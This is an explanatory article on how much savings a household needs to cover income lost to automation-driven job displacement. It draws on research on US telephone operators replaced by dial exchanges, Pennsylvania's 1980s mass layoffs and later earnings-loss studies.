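# Personal savings as a buffer against income lost to automation: how long displacement lasts and how much to hold

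## How savings cover lost pay, and how time without work is measured

Precautionary saving is saving because future income is uncertain. It usually takes the form of an emergency fund, which a household can draw on quickly to pay for housing, food and debts when wages stop. When an employer automates a task, it needs fewer people to do it, and some workers may lose their jobs or part of their hours. How well the fund covers their lost pay depends on how long they take to find another job and how much money still comes in meanwhile. The pay in the next job affects how fast they can rebuild the fund.

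Surveys of workers seldom record automation itself, but they do record displacement. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics, in its *Displaced Workers Summary* (2026), defines displaced workers as people aged 20 or over who lost or left a job because the employer closed or moved, had too little work for them, or abolished their position or shift. The bureau has surveyed them every two years since 1984. Its *Displaced Workers Technical Note* limits the group to employees, which leaves out self-employed people whose business failed. It also excludes workers whose seasonal job ended.

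Automation is not on the list of reasons. A clerk replaced by a computer would probably report an abolished position, but so would a clerk whose firm merged two departments. A freelance translator who lost every client to machine translation would not be counted.

### What a displaced worker loses

An emergency fund is best suited to covering the months without pay. Job loss can also do harm that lasts beyond those months, because the new job may pay less than the old one and may be easier to lose.

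Stevens (1995), in *Long-Term Effects of Job Displacement*, measured wages and earnings after job loss using the Panel Study of Income Dynamics, a survey that follows the same American families for decades. In the year after a job loss, wages were 12% lower and earnings were 25% lower, so roughly half of the earnings loss came from lower pay rates and the rest from working less. Six or more years later, both were still about 9% lower. But among workers who had avoided another displacement, earnings were only 1% lower and wages 4% lower, which suggests that repeated job losses caused much of the long-term decline.

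German social security records from 1975 to 2010 show a similar pattern. Jarosch (2021), in *Searching for Job Security and the Consequences of Job Loss*, used them to follow people who lost a job after at least three years in it. Over the next 20 years they lost on average 21.3% of what they would otherwise have earned, with later years discounted to present value. About 45% of that loss came from time out of work, which reflected a large and lasting rise in the risk of losing later jobs, and the rest came from lower wages. Jarosch's explanation is that people move over the years towards employers that pay better and rarely lay anyone off, and losing a job sends them back to lower-paying employers where layoffs are common. Losses varied enormously between workers, and neither study isolates jobs lost to automation. Still, both give reason to doubt that a fund will have to cover only one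 spell without work.

### Runway

The number of months that savings last is a simple division:

**runway = liquid savings ÷ monthly gap**

Liquid savings are money that a household can spend within days without a penalty or a forced sale. This includes money in a bank account but not the value of a house. These savings cover the monthly gap, which is the household's spending minus the income it still receives, such as unemployment benefit or a partner's pay.

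A household that brings home $6,000 a month, spends $5,000 and has $15,000 in the bank has saved three months of spending but only two and a half months of income. People use both measures, often without saying which, so advice to hold "three months" could mean $15,000 of spending or $18,000 of income for this household. The same $15,000 would equal even fewer months of pay before tax. The gap between the spending and income measures widens when a household spends a smaller share of its pay. One that spends half its take-home pay has twice as many months of spending in the bank as months of income.

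Neither ratio equals the runway, except by coincidence. If the household has a single earner and no other income, the gap is the full $5,000 and the money lasts three months. If a partner still brings home $3,500, the gap is $1,500 and the same $15,000 lasts ten months. Cutting spending reduces the gap by the same amount. A $500 cut would extend the savings from ten months to fifteen for the household with a partner's pay, but would add only a third of a month for the sole earner.

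Rebuilding the fund takes longer if the new job pays less. On the old pay, the household could save $1,000 a month and replace $15,000 in 15 months. If take-home pay in the new job is 12% lower, in line with Stevens's first-year figure for wages, it falls to $5,280, the monthly surplus shrinks to $280, and refilling the account takes about four and a half years. If a second job loss came within that time, the fund would be only partly refilled.

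### Unemployment benefit and severance pay

In the United States, each state runs its own unemployment insurance within federal guidelines. According to the Department of Labor's *State Unemployment Insurance Benefits*, a claimant must have lost work through no fault of their own and must have earned enough during a "base period", usually the first four of the last five completed calendar quarters. The state pays a percentage of past earnings, up to a cap, for no more than 26 weeks in most states. Extra weeks may be available when unemployment is high. The first payment generally takes two to three weeks to arrive, so even a worker with generous benefits needs some cash at the start. Benefits are subject to federal income tax and, according to a fact sheet from the federal health department (HHS), to state income tax in most states that have one.

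The replacement rate is the benefit as a share of the pay it replaces. A common formula sets the weekly benefit at 1/26 of wages in the worker's best-paid quarter. A quarter has 13 weeks, so this comes to half of weekly pay, up to a cap. The caps vary widely by state, as the Department of Labor's *Significant Provisions of State Unemployment Insurance Laws Effective January 2026* (2026) shows. Suppose the sole earner in the household above makes $7,800 a month before tax, or $1,800 a week. Washington State's formula gives about $900 a week, which is under its cap of $1,152, for up to 26 weeks. That is a replacement rate of 50%. In Florida the formula also gives $900, but the cap is $275, so the replacement rate is 15%, and payments stop after 12 weeks at most.

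Because benefits are time-limited, the monthly gap between spending and benefits grows when they run out partway through a long spell without work. If a household's savings outlast its benefits, the number of months its money lasts is its savings plus total benefits, divided by monthly spending. In Washington, $15,000 in savings and $23,400 in benefits last about 7.7 months, before tax. In Florida, where benefits total $3,300, the money lasts about 3.7 months. Dividing the Washington household's savings by the first month's gap would give more than 13 months, which is far too long because the gap rises from about $1,100 to $5,000 when benefits end.

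Severance pay is money an employer gives a worker when the job ends, either as a lump sum or as continued wages for some weeks. Employers often scale it to years of service. American federal law does not generally require severance, so it depends on a contract or company policy. In some states it delays or reduces unemployment benefits. A lump sum adds to liquid savings. Severance equal to two months of take-home pay would give the example household $12,000, enough for 2.4 months of spending.

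### Why published durations mislead

We have not yet specified the length of the spell, the unbroken period without a job. Official figures on spell length exist, but they do not measure what a saver needs to know.

The American figures come from the Current Population Survey, a monthly survey of about 60,000 households. Interviewers ask unemployed people how many weeks they have been looking for work. Someone who answers "ten" may start a job next week or still be looking a year later. The published average therefore describes unemployment that hasn't ended yet, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Concepts and Definitions (CPS)* warns against reading it as the time it takes to find a job. Ilg (2011), in *How long before the unemployed find jobs or quit looking?*, pointed out that analysts and news reports have often read it that way anyway.

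A survey on a given day records spells without work that are still in progress, so each looks shorter than it will turn out to be. The survey is also far more likely to include a long spell than a short one, which raises the average.

Suppose that every month nine people begin a spell of joblessness that will last one month, and one person begins a spell that will last twelve. Long spells are 10% of all spells. But a survey at any moment would find nine people in short spells and twelve in long ones, one from each of the past twelve months, so 12 of the 21 jobless people would be in long spells. Estimates of how long joblessness lasts therefore depend heavily on whether they count everyone who becomes jobless over a period or only those who are jobless at one moment.

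| Measure in the example | Months |
|---|---|
| Median completed spell, among people who begin one | 1 |
| Mean completed spell, among people who begin one | 2.1 |
| Median time so far, among people jobless today | 1.5 |
| Mean time so far, among people jobless today | 3.6 |
| Mean final length of the spells of people jobless today | 7.3 |

A survey of how long people have been out of work so far would give a figure of 3.6 months. That is longer than someone who has just lost a job can expect to be out of work, but much shorter than the total time the people surveyed will spend out of work.

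A quick way to get the 2.1 months is to divide the number of people unemployed by the number who become unemployed each month, here 21 ÷ 10. Hyman Kaitz used this method in 1970, and Horrigan (1987) applied it to January 1979 in *Time spent unemployed*. The published average that month was 11.1weeks, or 2.8 monthly survey periods, while the division gave 2.2 periods for the newly unemployed. Over-counting long spells had therefore raised the published average more than counting unfinished spells only up to the survey date had lowered it. The division works only while the flows in and out of unemployment are steady. When layoffs surge, the inflow rises before the total does, and the estimated duration can fall just as job prospects worsen. Horrigan therefore followed the people who became unemployed in January through later surveys. Using the two best-fitting curves, he estimated their average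 spell at 2.0 to 2.2 periods, close to the result of the simple division in that fairly calm year.

Even a correct mean can be a poor guide to how much to save. In the example, a fund that lasts the mean of 2.1 months is more than nine people in ten need, and it leaves the tenth almost ten months short. The median, the middle value when spells are ranked by length, is only one month and does not reflect how long the tenth person is out of work. Real data are skewed in the same way. People unemployed in 2002 had been out of work so far for a mean of 16.6 weeks and a median of 9.1, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Unemployment spells lengthened in 2002* (2003). Ilg prefers the median because a few extreme values do not distort it. The median is sensible for describing a typical job search, but an emergency fund is meant to cover the extremes, so a saver also wants to know what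 share of spells last beyond six months or a year.

### The job-finding rate

That share depends on the job-finding rate, the share of jobless people who find a job in a given month. If the rate stayed at 30%, then 70% of a group would still be jobless after one month, 49% after two, and 1.4% after a year.

In practice, the monthly chance of finding work falls the longer people are unemployed. Ilg found that in 2010, a bad year for job seekers, people unemployed for less than five weeks had about a 30% chance of being in work the following month. After 27 weeks or more, the chance was 10%. If the rate held at 30% for six months and then dropped to 10%, about 6% of the group would still be jobless after a year, more than four times as many as if the rate had stayed at 30%.

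Part of this decline occurs because people with good prospects find work first, so those still searching are increasingly the ones whose chances were poor from the start. In the example, nine in ten people find work within a month and then nobody does for almost a year, though no individual's prospects have changed. Being out of work for a long time may also lower a person's chances, because skills may fade and employers may distrust a long gap. A person four months into a search cannot easily tell which of these explanations applies, but either way the remaining wait is probably longer than the average for people who have just lost a job.

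Ahn and Hamilton (2019), in *Measuring Labor-Force Participation and the Incidence and Duration of Unemployment*, found that the survey data behind these calculations are inconsistent. In 2011, people who had been unemployed for more than six months had a 31% chance of leaving unemployment within the next month, which fits an average duration of around three months, but the official average was 40 weeks. One cause is that many people count from their last significant job and ignore short jobs or breaks in their search since then, so the official average overstates the length of unbroken spells. The longer count may still be more relevant to a household living on savings, because two weeks of temporary work add little to those savings.

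People can also leave the unemployment count without finding work. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *How the Government Measures Unemployment* explains that people without a job count as unemployed only if they are available for work and have actively looked for it in the past four weeks, unless they are waiting for recall from a temporary layoff. Those who stop looking are no longer counted, even if they still want a job. Attending a training course is not active search, so a displaced worker who retrains full time and sends out no applications is not counted as unemployed. Ilg found that people who gave up looking in 2010 had typically been looking for about 20 weeks, but their time without pay continued after they left the count. The displaced-worker survey is more useful for deciding how much to save because it asks how long people went without work and whether they used up their benefits,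 though it relies on their memory of up to three years.

### Sudden and gradual displacement

Displacement is sudden when pay stops on a particular date because the employer closes, lays people off or abolishes the position. It is gradual when work at an employer or in an occupation declines over years, through shorter hours, smaller raises, unfilled vacancies and workers leaving one at a time.

Unemployment figures measure gradual displacement poorly because anyone who did even one hour of paid work in the survey week counts as employed. The Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes a separate count of people who work part time because business is slack or they cannot find full-time work, but their lost hours are never recorded as a spell of unemployment.

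If the example earner loses a quarter of their hours and take-home pay falls in proportion to $4,500, the household is short $500 a month, and the $15,000 lasts 30 months instead of three. That leaves time to cut spending or change occupation, but the household may also spend much of the fund before the job ends. After 18 months of short hours it has $6,000 left, which covers little more than a month of spending if the job then disappears. Washington bases benefits on recent wages, so the weekly benefit would by then have dropped from about $900 to about $675.

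The pace of technological change does not determine which kind of displacement a worker experiences. An occupation can shrink over decades, even though each worker who is laid off loses the job on a single day. An employer can also automate a task overnight without laying anyone off, by no longer hiring for it. The loss then falls on people who would otherwise have been hired, and surveys of displaced workers do not count them.

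## Telephone operators replaced by dial exchanges, 1920–1940

In 1920, most Americans who made a telephone call had to ask an operator to connect it. The operator sat at a switchboard in the local exchange, where the neighbourhood's telephone lines met, and joined two of them with a cord. About 2% of working women in the United States were operators, and most of these operators were 25 or younger. Their main employer was AT&T, the largest employer in the country, which ran most of the network through regional "Bell" companies. Over the next two decades, AT&T installed machines that let callers dial numbers themselves. Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, traced what happened to the operators and to the younger women who would otherwise have followed them into the job.

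### Sudden in each city, slow across the country

The first commercial automatic switchboard went into service in La Porte, Indiana, in 1892, according to a Bureau of Labor Statistics study of the dial telephone (1932). AT&T began experimenting with such equipment in 1902 but found that operators were cheaper and worked better. That changed as the network grew. Each new subscriber was another person everyone else might call, so operators had more switchboard positions to learn and more calls had to pass through several operators. In 1917 AT&T's engineers began recommending machines for large cities. In a companion paper, Feigenbaum and Gross attribute the long delay to how much else in the business depended on operators. They find that AT&T first had to adapt the company and the machines to each other, and that even then the machines were profitable only in larger markets.

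Each conversion took two to three years to prepare. The company needed approval from regulators, new equipment, a dial telephone for every subscriber and a new directory. The "cutover", when engineers disconnected the manual switchboards and connected the lines to the machines, took a few minutes. Cities with fewer than 100,000 people usually converted all at once, and larger ones exchange by exchange.

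The national change to dial took about 60 years. Dial telephones were 32% of Bell telephones in 1930 and 60% in 1940, and AT&T converted the last exchanges in 1978. Similar towns could switch many years apart. Lawrence, Massachusetts, switched in December 1924, and Lowell, ten miles away, switched in March 1939.

Operators could learn little about their risk of losing work from national job counts, and an operator in Lawrence would have learned more from the local newspaper. The Bell companies employed 118,470 operators in 1921 and 161,669 in 1929. The number grew because Americans were making many more calls, even though the dial share of Bell telephones rose from 3% to 26% in those years. Operator employment fell in the Depression and then recovered. ETHW's *Telephone Operators*, an article on an engineering history site, puts the peak at more than 350,000 operators, in the late 1940s.

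### How the exchanges shed staff

The Bureau of Labor Statistics estimated that full conversion to dial eliminated about two-thirds of the operator jobs that manual switching would have needed for the same calls. The remaining operators were still needed for long-distance calls, enquiries and emergencies. Where another company handled the long-distance calls, the loss was over 90%.

The bureau published yearly staff figures for one exchange that switched almost all its telephones to dial between the 1926 and 1927 counts:

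| Year | Experienced | Trainees | All operators |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1925 | 214 | 74 | 288 |
| 1926 | 244 | 35 | 279 |
| 1927 | 186 | 1 | 187 |
| 1928 | 157 | 0 | 157 |
| 1929 | 123 | 6 | 129 |
| 1930 | 120 | 4 | 124 |

The exchange had already halved its intake of trainees before the switch to dial, and then almost stopped training anyone. The number of operators fell by 92 in the year of the switch and by another 63 over the next three years. As many as 40% of operators resigned in a normal year, which would have been about 110 people at this exchange. The company could therefore in principle have made the whole cut without dismissing anyone, but the bureau did not record how many of the 92 resigned, moved to another exchange or lost their jobs.

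The bureau believed that automation had directly caused "relatively little unemployment" before 1929, because of resignations, transfers and plentiful work elsewhere. All three became scarce in the Depression. One exchange with 591 operators converted after the downturn began and had so many surplus staff that it kept many on part time, with less pay. In November 1931 a telephone company promised to keep all its regular operators through a coming cutover, but warned that they might have to work part time.

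The promise did not cover temporary operators. Companies routinely hired them before a cutover, when preparations made the exchange harder to run, and let them go afterwards. The bureau's article describes transfers and shorter hours in some detail but does not mention severance pay.

### Operators at the next census

To measure the effect on individual women, Feigenbaum and Gross needed the date of every cutover to dial. They took the dates for 164 American cities from an AT&T list and the rest from some 26,000 newspaper pages. Their main analysis covers about 2,850 cities that had populations of up to 100,000 in 1920, of which 261 had a cutover by 1940.

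Feigenbaum and Gross then had to find the same women in two censuses ten years apart. Most women changed their surname when they married, which makes them hard to trace, so earlier studies that linked censuses mostly followed men. Feigenbaum and Gross used FamilySearch, a genealogy site where people attach census records to their family trees. They found about 16,000 of the 1920 operators in the 1930 census and 11,000 of the 1930 operators in the 1940 census. That is about one operator in six, and women whose descendants research their family history are surely over-represented, so they weighted the sample to resemble all operators. The chance of finding a woman was unrelated to whether her city had a cutover.

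For about three-quarters of the operators they also found similar women to compare them with, nearly five each on average. These women had other jobs, lived in the same neighbourhood, and matched the operator on race, marital status, whether they had children, whether they and their parents were born in the United States, and age to within five years. The estimate is a difference between two differences:

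**effect of a cutover = (operators − similar women, in cities with a cutover) − (operators − similar women, in cities without one)**

Comparing operators with other working women in the same city removes the effects of anything that affected them all, such as a local slump. Subtracting the same gap in cities that had not automated operators' work accounts for other differences between operators' careers and those of other women.

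The results, in percentage points:

| Age at the first census | Still a telephone operator | In paid work at all | In a lower-paying occupation, if working |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ages | −8.7 | −4.2 | +10.5 |
| 16–20 | −5.0 | −4.1 | +7.4 |
| 21–25 | −7.4 | −2.6 | +12.5 |
| 26 and over | −13.9 | −6.6 | +9.0 |

The drop in the first column is only about 9 points, even though the technology removed most of the jobs, because few operators stayed for a decade anyway. In cities without a cutover, operators were only about 25 points more likely than similar women to be operators at the next census, so the cutover removed about a third of the long careers. Women over 25 were the most likely to stay, and they lost the most. Their fall in paid work was about half as large as their fall in operator jobs. The employment effects for the two younger groups are less certain, and the one for women aged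 21 to 25 could be due to chance.

Few of the women moved to other switchboards. Feigenbaum and Gross found hardly any increase in moves to office-building switchboards after cutovers, although ETHW's article reports that many operators made this move. They also found only a 1-point rise in other jobs at telephone companies. Some operators, especially those over 20, moved to another town.

Those still working ended up in occupations that paid about 5% less than the ones they would otherwise have reached. This figure uses the median earnings of women in each occupation in 1940, because the census did not collect wages before then. It therefore leaves out the further loss to any woman who earned less than others in her new occupation because she was starting again.

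These averages probably understate the effect of a cutover on the women who were working as operators when it happened. Turnover was so high that many of the operators in the 1920 census, who are all included in the average, had left long before their exchange switched to dial. The time between the cutover and the second census also varied. The two censuses were ten years apart, but the second came anywhere from a few months to almost ten years after the cutover. In Lawrence, the gap was a little over five years.

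### Young women who came later

When a city converted to dial, the number of women aged 16 to 25 working as operators immediately fell by 50% to 80% and stayed down, but the share of young women in paid work did not fall. Feigenbaum and Gross compared each new generation of young women in cities before and after conversion, and looked at white, American-born women because AT&T hired few others. The share of this group working as operators fell by 0.66 percentage points, while the share in any paid work rose by 0.03 percentage points.

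The second number has a margin of error of about 0.8 points either way, so a fall big enough to match all the lost operator jobs is unlikely but possible. The better evidence is that other jobs grew by about as much as operator jobs shrank. Among young women who worked, the share employed as operators fell by 1.5 points, while the share in restaurant work rose by 0.8 points and the share working as typists, stenographers and secretaries rose by 0.5. Most of the growth in secretarial jobs was in local industries that had not employed such workers before. For example, a doctor might hire a stenographer to take notes on patients.

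The replacement jobs were not always as good. Women aged 21 to 25 moved largely into secretarial work that paid about as well as the switchboard, but teenagers more often became waitresses, and the typical pay of the occupations they worked in fell by about 2%. In the cities where the Depression began most severely, young women's employment did fall after exchanges converted to dial. New jobs appeared when employers had money to hire, and operators could not choose whether their exchanges converted before or during the Depression.

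Total employment is a poor guide to an individual worker's risk. A city could lose most of its operator jobs and, a few years later, have as many young women in work as before, but many of the new jobs went to women who had never been operators. Women who had spent years as operators were the least likely to benefit. Feigenbaum and Gross attribute this to skills that were useful only in that job.

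### Notice, time out of work and savings

None of this shows how long the women were out of work. A woman who was jobless for eight months in 1925 but employed in 1930 looks the same in the census as one who worked throughout. A woman with no occupation in 1930 may have been looking for work for months, or she may have married and left by choice. Fewer than half of all the women in the study, operators or not, were in paid work at the second census.

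A 1933 report by Ethel Best for the Women's Bureau of the US Department of Labor, which Feigenbaum and Gross summarise, comes closest to a direct record. It covers 78 displaced operators in two cities. A year later, 18 were back with the telephone company, some of them in other towns, and 33 had jobs elsewhere, mostly in shops, offices and private switchboards. That left 27, about a third, in neither group. Many of those who found work had been unemployed first and then earned less. Two cities are too few to generalise from, and some of the 27 had probably stopped looking. But if half of the 27 still wanted a job, about one displaced operator in six would have needed savings to last more than a year.

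Many operators may have needed less in savings than that suggests, because they did not run a household alone. Telephone companies preferred applicants who lived at home or with close relatives. A daughter whose parents paid the rent had few expenses to cover when her wages stopped, so modest savings could have lasted her a long time. This was less true of later operators. Between 1920 and 1940, the share who were married rose from 12% to 40%, and the share who were young white women born in the United States fell from 69% to 28%.

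Operators also had a chance to prepare, which most displaced workers lack. A conversion took years to plan, and newspapers announced it because subscribers had to know when to start dialling. The household in the earlier example, which takes home $6,000 a month and spends $5,000, could save another $24,000 with two years' warning. Added to its existing $15,000, that would cover almost eight months without income instead of three. It is less clear how much warning operators had, since a company could start planning well before it told its staff.

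A fund of that size would have supported many operators until their next job, but it would have done less to offset lower pay in that job. A 5% pay cut costs the example household $300 a month, or $36,000 over ten years, more than twice its original savings. The household can manage this because it still takes home more than it spends, though it would rebuild its fund more slowly. The women over 25 who never worked again lost much more income, and if their household had no other wage, even eight months of savings would only have delayed the shortfall.

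## Pennsylvania workers in the mass layoffs of the 1980s

Pennsylvania employers reported each worker's pay to the state every quarter for unemployment insurance. These records are much fuller than the census records of telephone operators, which cannot show how a woman's pay changed in the months and years after a cutover. *Long-term earnings losses of high-seniority displaced workers* (Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan, 1993) used the Pennsylvania reports to follow 5% of the state's workers from 1974 to 1986. Economists still compare new estimates of the cost of sudden job loss with the paper's estimates.

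### Measuring the loss

The reports did not include the reason a job ended. Jacobson and colleagues therefore looked for people who had left a firm in serious trouble, defined as one with a workforce at least 30% below its late-1970s peak in the year after the person left. Some of these people may have quit, but most had probably lost their jobs because the firm closed or cut staff. All had worked at the firm for at least six years. The group had 6,435 people. Their median age in 1979 was 37, and about three-quarters came from manufacturing.

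The comparison group was workers who stayed with one employer through 1986. They already earned more in the 1970s, so the estimated loss is the amount by which the gap between the two groups widened. These are the figures for people who left in the last quarter of 1981, in 1987 dollars:

| Average yearly pay | 1974–79 | 1982 | 1986 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost their jobs in late 1981 | $21,868 | $15,669 | $19,759 |
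| Stayed with one employer | $24,672 | $24,748 | $27,767 |
| Gap | $2,804 | $9,079 | $8,008 |

By 1986 the pay gap between stayers and job losers was about $5,200 wider than in the 1970s. Of that, $2,100 was a fall in the job losers' pay, and the other $3,100 was pay growth they missed. In 1982, almost all of the $6,300 loss was a fall in pay. Both kinds of loss make workers poorer than they would have been, but missed raises do not leave a household unable to pay its existing bills.

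### Pay before and after the layoff

Among all workers who left between 1980 and 1986, pay began to fall below its expected level about three years before the job ended. In the final quarter, the shortfall was about $1,000, or 16% of a normal quarter's pay. Temporary layoffs explain about half of the decline before separation. Many households had therefore already lost income, and may have started drawing on their savings, before the job ended.

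In the first year after leaving, these workers earned $9,676 less than expected, or 39.6% of their 1979 pay. They recovered some of the loss over the next two years and very little after that. In the fifth year they were still $6,575 short, or 26.9%. An earlier paper from the same project, Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan's *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (1992), put the loss at 25% six years after the job ended.

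Most of the loss came from lower pay in new jobs. Nearly everyone in the sample had stable work within a year and a half, and by then they had lost about $20,000 on average. If the shortfall in their earnings after that continued until they retired at 65, the total loss would be about $80,000 in present value. Even if unemployment had caused all of the first $20,000, it would account for only a quarter of the total.

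The sample partly explains that result. Roughly 25% of the long-serving workers who left their jobs never again appeared in the state's pay records. Jacobson and colleagues excluded this group because they could not tell who was jobless and who had moved away or become self-employed. Counting them as having zero earnings would have raised the estimated losses by about 15 percentage points. The published figures are therefore a poor guide to the losses of people who never found another job.

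The workers who were out of work longest also tended to take the largest pay cuts. Among those who collected at least 26 weeks of unemployment benefit, median weekly pay in the new job was 41% lower than before. The median cut was 11.5% for those who collected benefits for less time and 1.5% for those who collected none. A household that uses up its savings during a long search is therefore likely to have the least left each month to rebuild them.

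### The same losses on a salary of $60,000

Suppose a worker who earned $60,000 a year before the firm's troubles began loses the same shares of pay. Jacobson and colleagues published percentages for only the first and fifth years, so this calculation uses the fifth-year figure for years two to six. That probably understates the loss, because pay was still recovering in the second and third years.

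| Period | Share of former pay lost | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| First year | 39.6% | $23,760 |
| Each of the next five years | 26.9% | $16,140 |
| Next five years together | | $80,700 |
| All six years | | $104,460 |

Savings of five months' pay, or $25,000, would cover the worker's first-year loss with a little left over, but less than a quarter of the six-year loss. Someone who planned only for the time spent looking for work would have prepared for the first-year loss but not the much larger six-year one.

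The worker would not necessarily need $104,460 in savings, because some of that loss is raises that never came. Among those who left in late 1981, about 40% of the loss by 1986 came from earning less than they had before. At that proportion, the $60,000 worker would be earning about $6,500 a year less than before in the fifth year, or $540 a month before tax. A household that used to spend everything it earned would have to cut its spending or draw on savings every month. At that rate, $25,000 would last less than four years, and the household would probably have already spent much of it during the job search.

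### Recessions make the loss larger

Pennsylvania had a severe recession in 1982 and 1983, so its laid-off workers may have lost more than most. Davis and von Wachter (2011), in *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss*, used national Social Security records to compare workers' losses in good years and bad ones. They studied men aged 50 or younger who had spent at least three years at a firm with 50 or more employees and lost their jobs when it cut at least 30% of its staff. Their averages include men with no earnings.

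Men who lost their jobs in recessions earned 39% less in the first year than they otherwise would have, almost the same loss as in Pennsylvania. For men who lost their jobs in expansions, the loss was 25%. Between 10 and 20 years later, the recession group still earned 15% to 20% less than they would have, and the expansion group about 10% less.

Davis and von Wachter also added up the losses over 20 years, discounting later years by 5% a year. The last column applies their results to a salary of $60,000:

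| US unemployment rate in the year of the layoff | Loss, in years of former pay | Loss on $60,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Below 5% | 1.06 | $63,600 |
| 5.0–5.9% | 1.56 | $93,600 |
| 6.0–6.9% | 1.58 | $94,800 |
| 7.0–7.9% | 2.07 | $124,200 |
| 8% or more | 2.82 | $169,200 |

Women lost about 1.5 years of pay on average, and 3.3 years if they lost their jobs in a recession. These totals are less certain than the first-year figures because Davis and von Wachter had to project the losses beyond the tenth year. The unemployment rate also explains only about a quarter of the variation between one year's layoffs and another's. Still, the pattern is bad for savers because layoffs are more common in recessions, when the people who lose their jobs also lose the most pay.

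### Fewer hours, lower-paying employers and lost skills

Pennsylvania's records gave total pay but not hours, so Jacobson and colleagues could not distinguish lower hourly wages from fewer hours. Washington State requires employers to report both pay and hours. *Sources of Displaced Workers' Long-Term Earnings Losses* (Lachowska, Mas and Woodbury, 2018) used Washington's records to study people who had held their jobs for at least six years before losing them in mass layoffs between 2008 and 2010.

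In the quarter after they lost their jobs, the laid-off workers earned 49% less than comparable workers who kept theirs. Reduced hours accounted for about three-quarters of the loss. Five years later they were working almost as much as before but still earned 16% less. By then, lower hourly wages accounted for about 70% of the loss and shorter hours for about 30%.

Lachowska and colleagues then divided the fall in hourly wages into three parts. Only 17% of the fall came from moving to employers that paid everyone less. 70% of the workers moved to employers whose general pay was as good or better, but most still took a cut. Another 57% of the fall came from losing a job that had suited the worker unusually well, for example because the employer had a particular use for that person's skills. The remaining 26% covers everything else, such as lost seniority or new employers' doubts about someone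 who has lost a job. Lost skills could be part of either of the last two parts, so the study does not give a separate figure for them.

In Pennsylvania, even manufacturing workers who found new jobs in the same narrow industry earned 17% less than expected in the fifth year. Knowing the industry evidently did not protect them, which fits the idea that much of their old pay depended on their particular employer. Germany may be different, since Lachowska and colleagues cite research that attributes almost all of the wage loss there to lower-paying employers. That is closer to Jarosch's account, in which people fall back to worse firms. Lachowska and colleagues suggest that Germany's formal occupational training may make skills easier to take to a new employer.

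### Is 25% too high?

Later estimates are mostly lower. Couch and Placzek (2010), in *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers Revisited*, found that displaced workers in Connecticut lost more than 30% of their earnings at first and up to 15% after six years. They attribute the larger losses in Pennsylvania to the unusually high share of workers there who collected unemployment benefits, since benefit recipients had most of the losses in both states.

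A more basic objection is that Jacobson and colleagues compared job losers with people who kept the same job until at least 1986, which nobody can count on doing. The Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland's *Measuring the True Impact of Job Loss on Future Earnings* (2017) illustrates the problem with a simulation. Every worker has a 15% chance of losing their job in each period, and anyone who does finds another at the old wage in the next period, so losing a job has no lasting effect. But comparing job losers with people who never lose a job shows a permanent 15% loss, because only the job losers are exposed to further layoffs.

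The bank's economist, Pawel Krolikowski, then used a comparison group of real American workers who kept their jobs in a given year but might lose them later. The estimated loss was still about 30% in the first year, but it shrank over time and was undetectable after eight years. In *Choosing a Control Group for Displaced Workers* (2017), the same change reduces the estimated long-run loss from 25% to as little as 5%.

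The true cost probably lies between those figures. Stevens and Jarosch both found that people who lose one job are more likely to lose the next, so some of the later layoffs that Krolikowski's method separates out are consequences of the first. Krolikowski acknowledges that the method can underestimate the cost. Davis and von Wachter required workers in their comparison group to stay in their jobs for only three years, and still found losses of about 10% a decade later, even in good times.

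Losses also vary widely between workers. In *Adjusters and Casualties*, Hanushek, Janssen and colleagues (2025) studied workers at German firms that closed between 2000 and 2005, comparing each worker with up to 20 similar people. The most common loss was three months' pay over five years, and nearly a quarter of the workers earned more than the people they were compared with. A small group with very large losses raised the average. On a $60,000 salary, three months' pay is $15,000, while the Pennsylvania averages imply a five-year loss of about $88,000. Savings meant for a few months of job searching could cover the most common German loss in full but would do little for the workers who lost most. Workers could not easily have predicted their own losses, because characteristics such as age, sex and education explained less than 20% of the variation.

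### How well the case fits automation

None of these studies identified why the firms shrank. Many of the Pennsylvania workers came from the steel industry, which was in steep decline, and the losses there were much larger than elsewhere:

| Pennsylvania workers | First-year loss | Fifth-year loss |
|---|---|---|
| Primary metals, including steel | 58.2% | 40.0% |
| Wholesale and retail trade | 42.8% | 28.8% |
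| Finance, insurance and real estate | 17.7% | 3.5% |
| Pittsburgh, 1982 (weak job market) | 49.8% | 33.9% |
| Philadelphia, 1985 (strong job market) | 28.4% | 19.1% |

Finance workers did better overall in the table because their industry was growing quickly and pay in it was rising. When Jacobson and colleagues compared job losers only with people who had stayed in the same industry, the loss was about 25% in both metals and finance. If employers automated the same office tasks everywhere at once, finance workers' advantage could disappear. Displaced workers might also have to leave their line of work. In Pennsylvania, displaced manufacturing workers who left manufacturing lost 38% in the fifth year, about twice as much as those who stayed in it. Some of that difference may arise because the people with the worst prospects had to leave.

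The Washington workers are a better guide to office jobs. Only 28% came from manufacturing, while 38% came from a group of industries that includes information, finance, and professional and administrative services. Their 16% loss after five years suggests that lasting pay cuts also happen outside steel towns, although these workers too lost their jobs in a deep recession.

Length of service also limits the comparison, because workers with as many years in the job as the Pennsylvania group made up only about 18% of Americans displaced between 1980 and 1986. Davis and von Wachter report slightly smaller losses for men with three to five years in the job, and some loss even for people with less than three. Although recent hires have less pay to lose, they have also had less time to save.

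Automation may also remove a few jobs at a time from an otherwise healthy firm. The closest comparison in Pennsylvania is with people who left firms that had no mass layoff. Jacobson and colleagues found that these workers' pay fell only half as much as it did for workers in mass layoffs, and recovered within three to five years. Many of them had probably left by choice, so those figures are likely too optimistic for someone whose job is automated. Dutch records of firms' spending on automation allow a more direct comparison between automation and mass layoffs.

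## Dutch firms that automated and Swedish occupations that shrank

Since 2000, the Dutch statistics office has collected yearly figures on how much firms spend on automation. Researchers can link these to records of each worker's jobs, pay and benefits to follow people whose employer automated without announcing any layoffs. Bessen, Goos and colleagues (2025) used these data in *What Happens to Workers at Firms that Automate?* and found that long-serving workers lost an average of about one month's pay, or 9% of a year's pay, over five years. Swedish records cover people whose whole occupation shrank over almost three decades, and their average losses were also modest. But both averages include many people who lost nothing, so neither is a good guide to what a displaced worker needs.

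### How the Dutch study isolated automation

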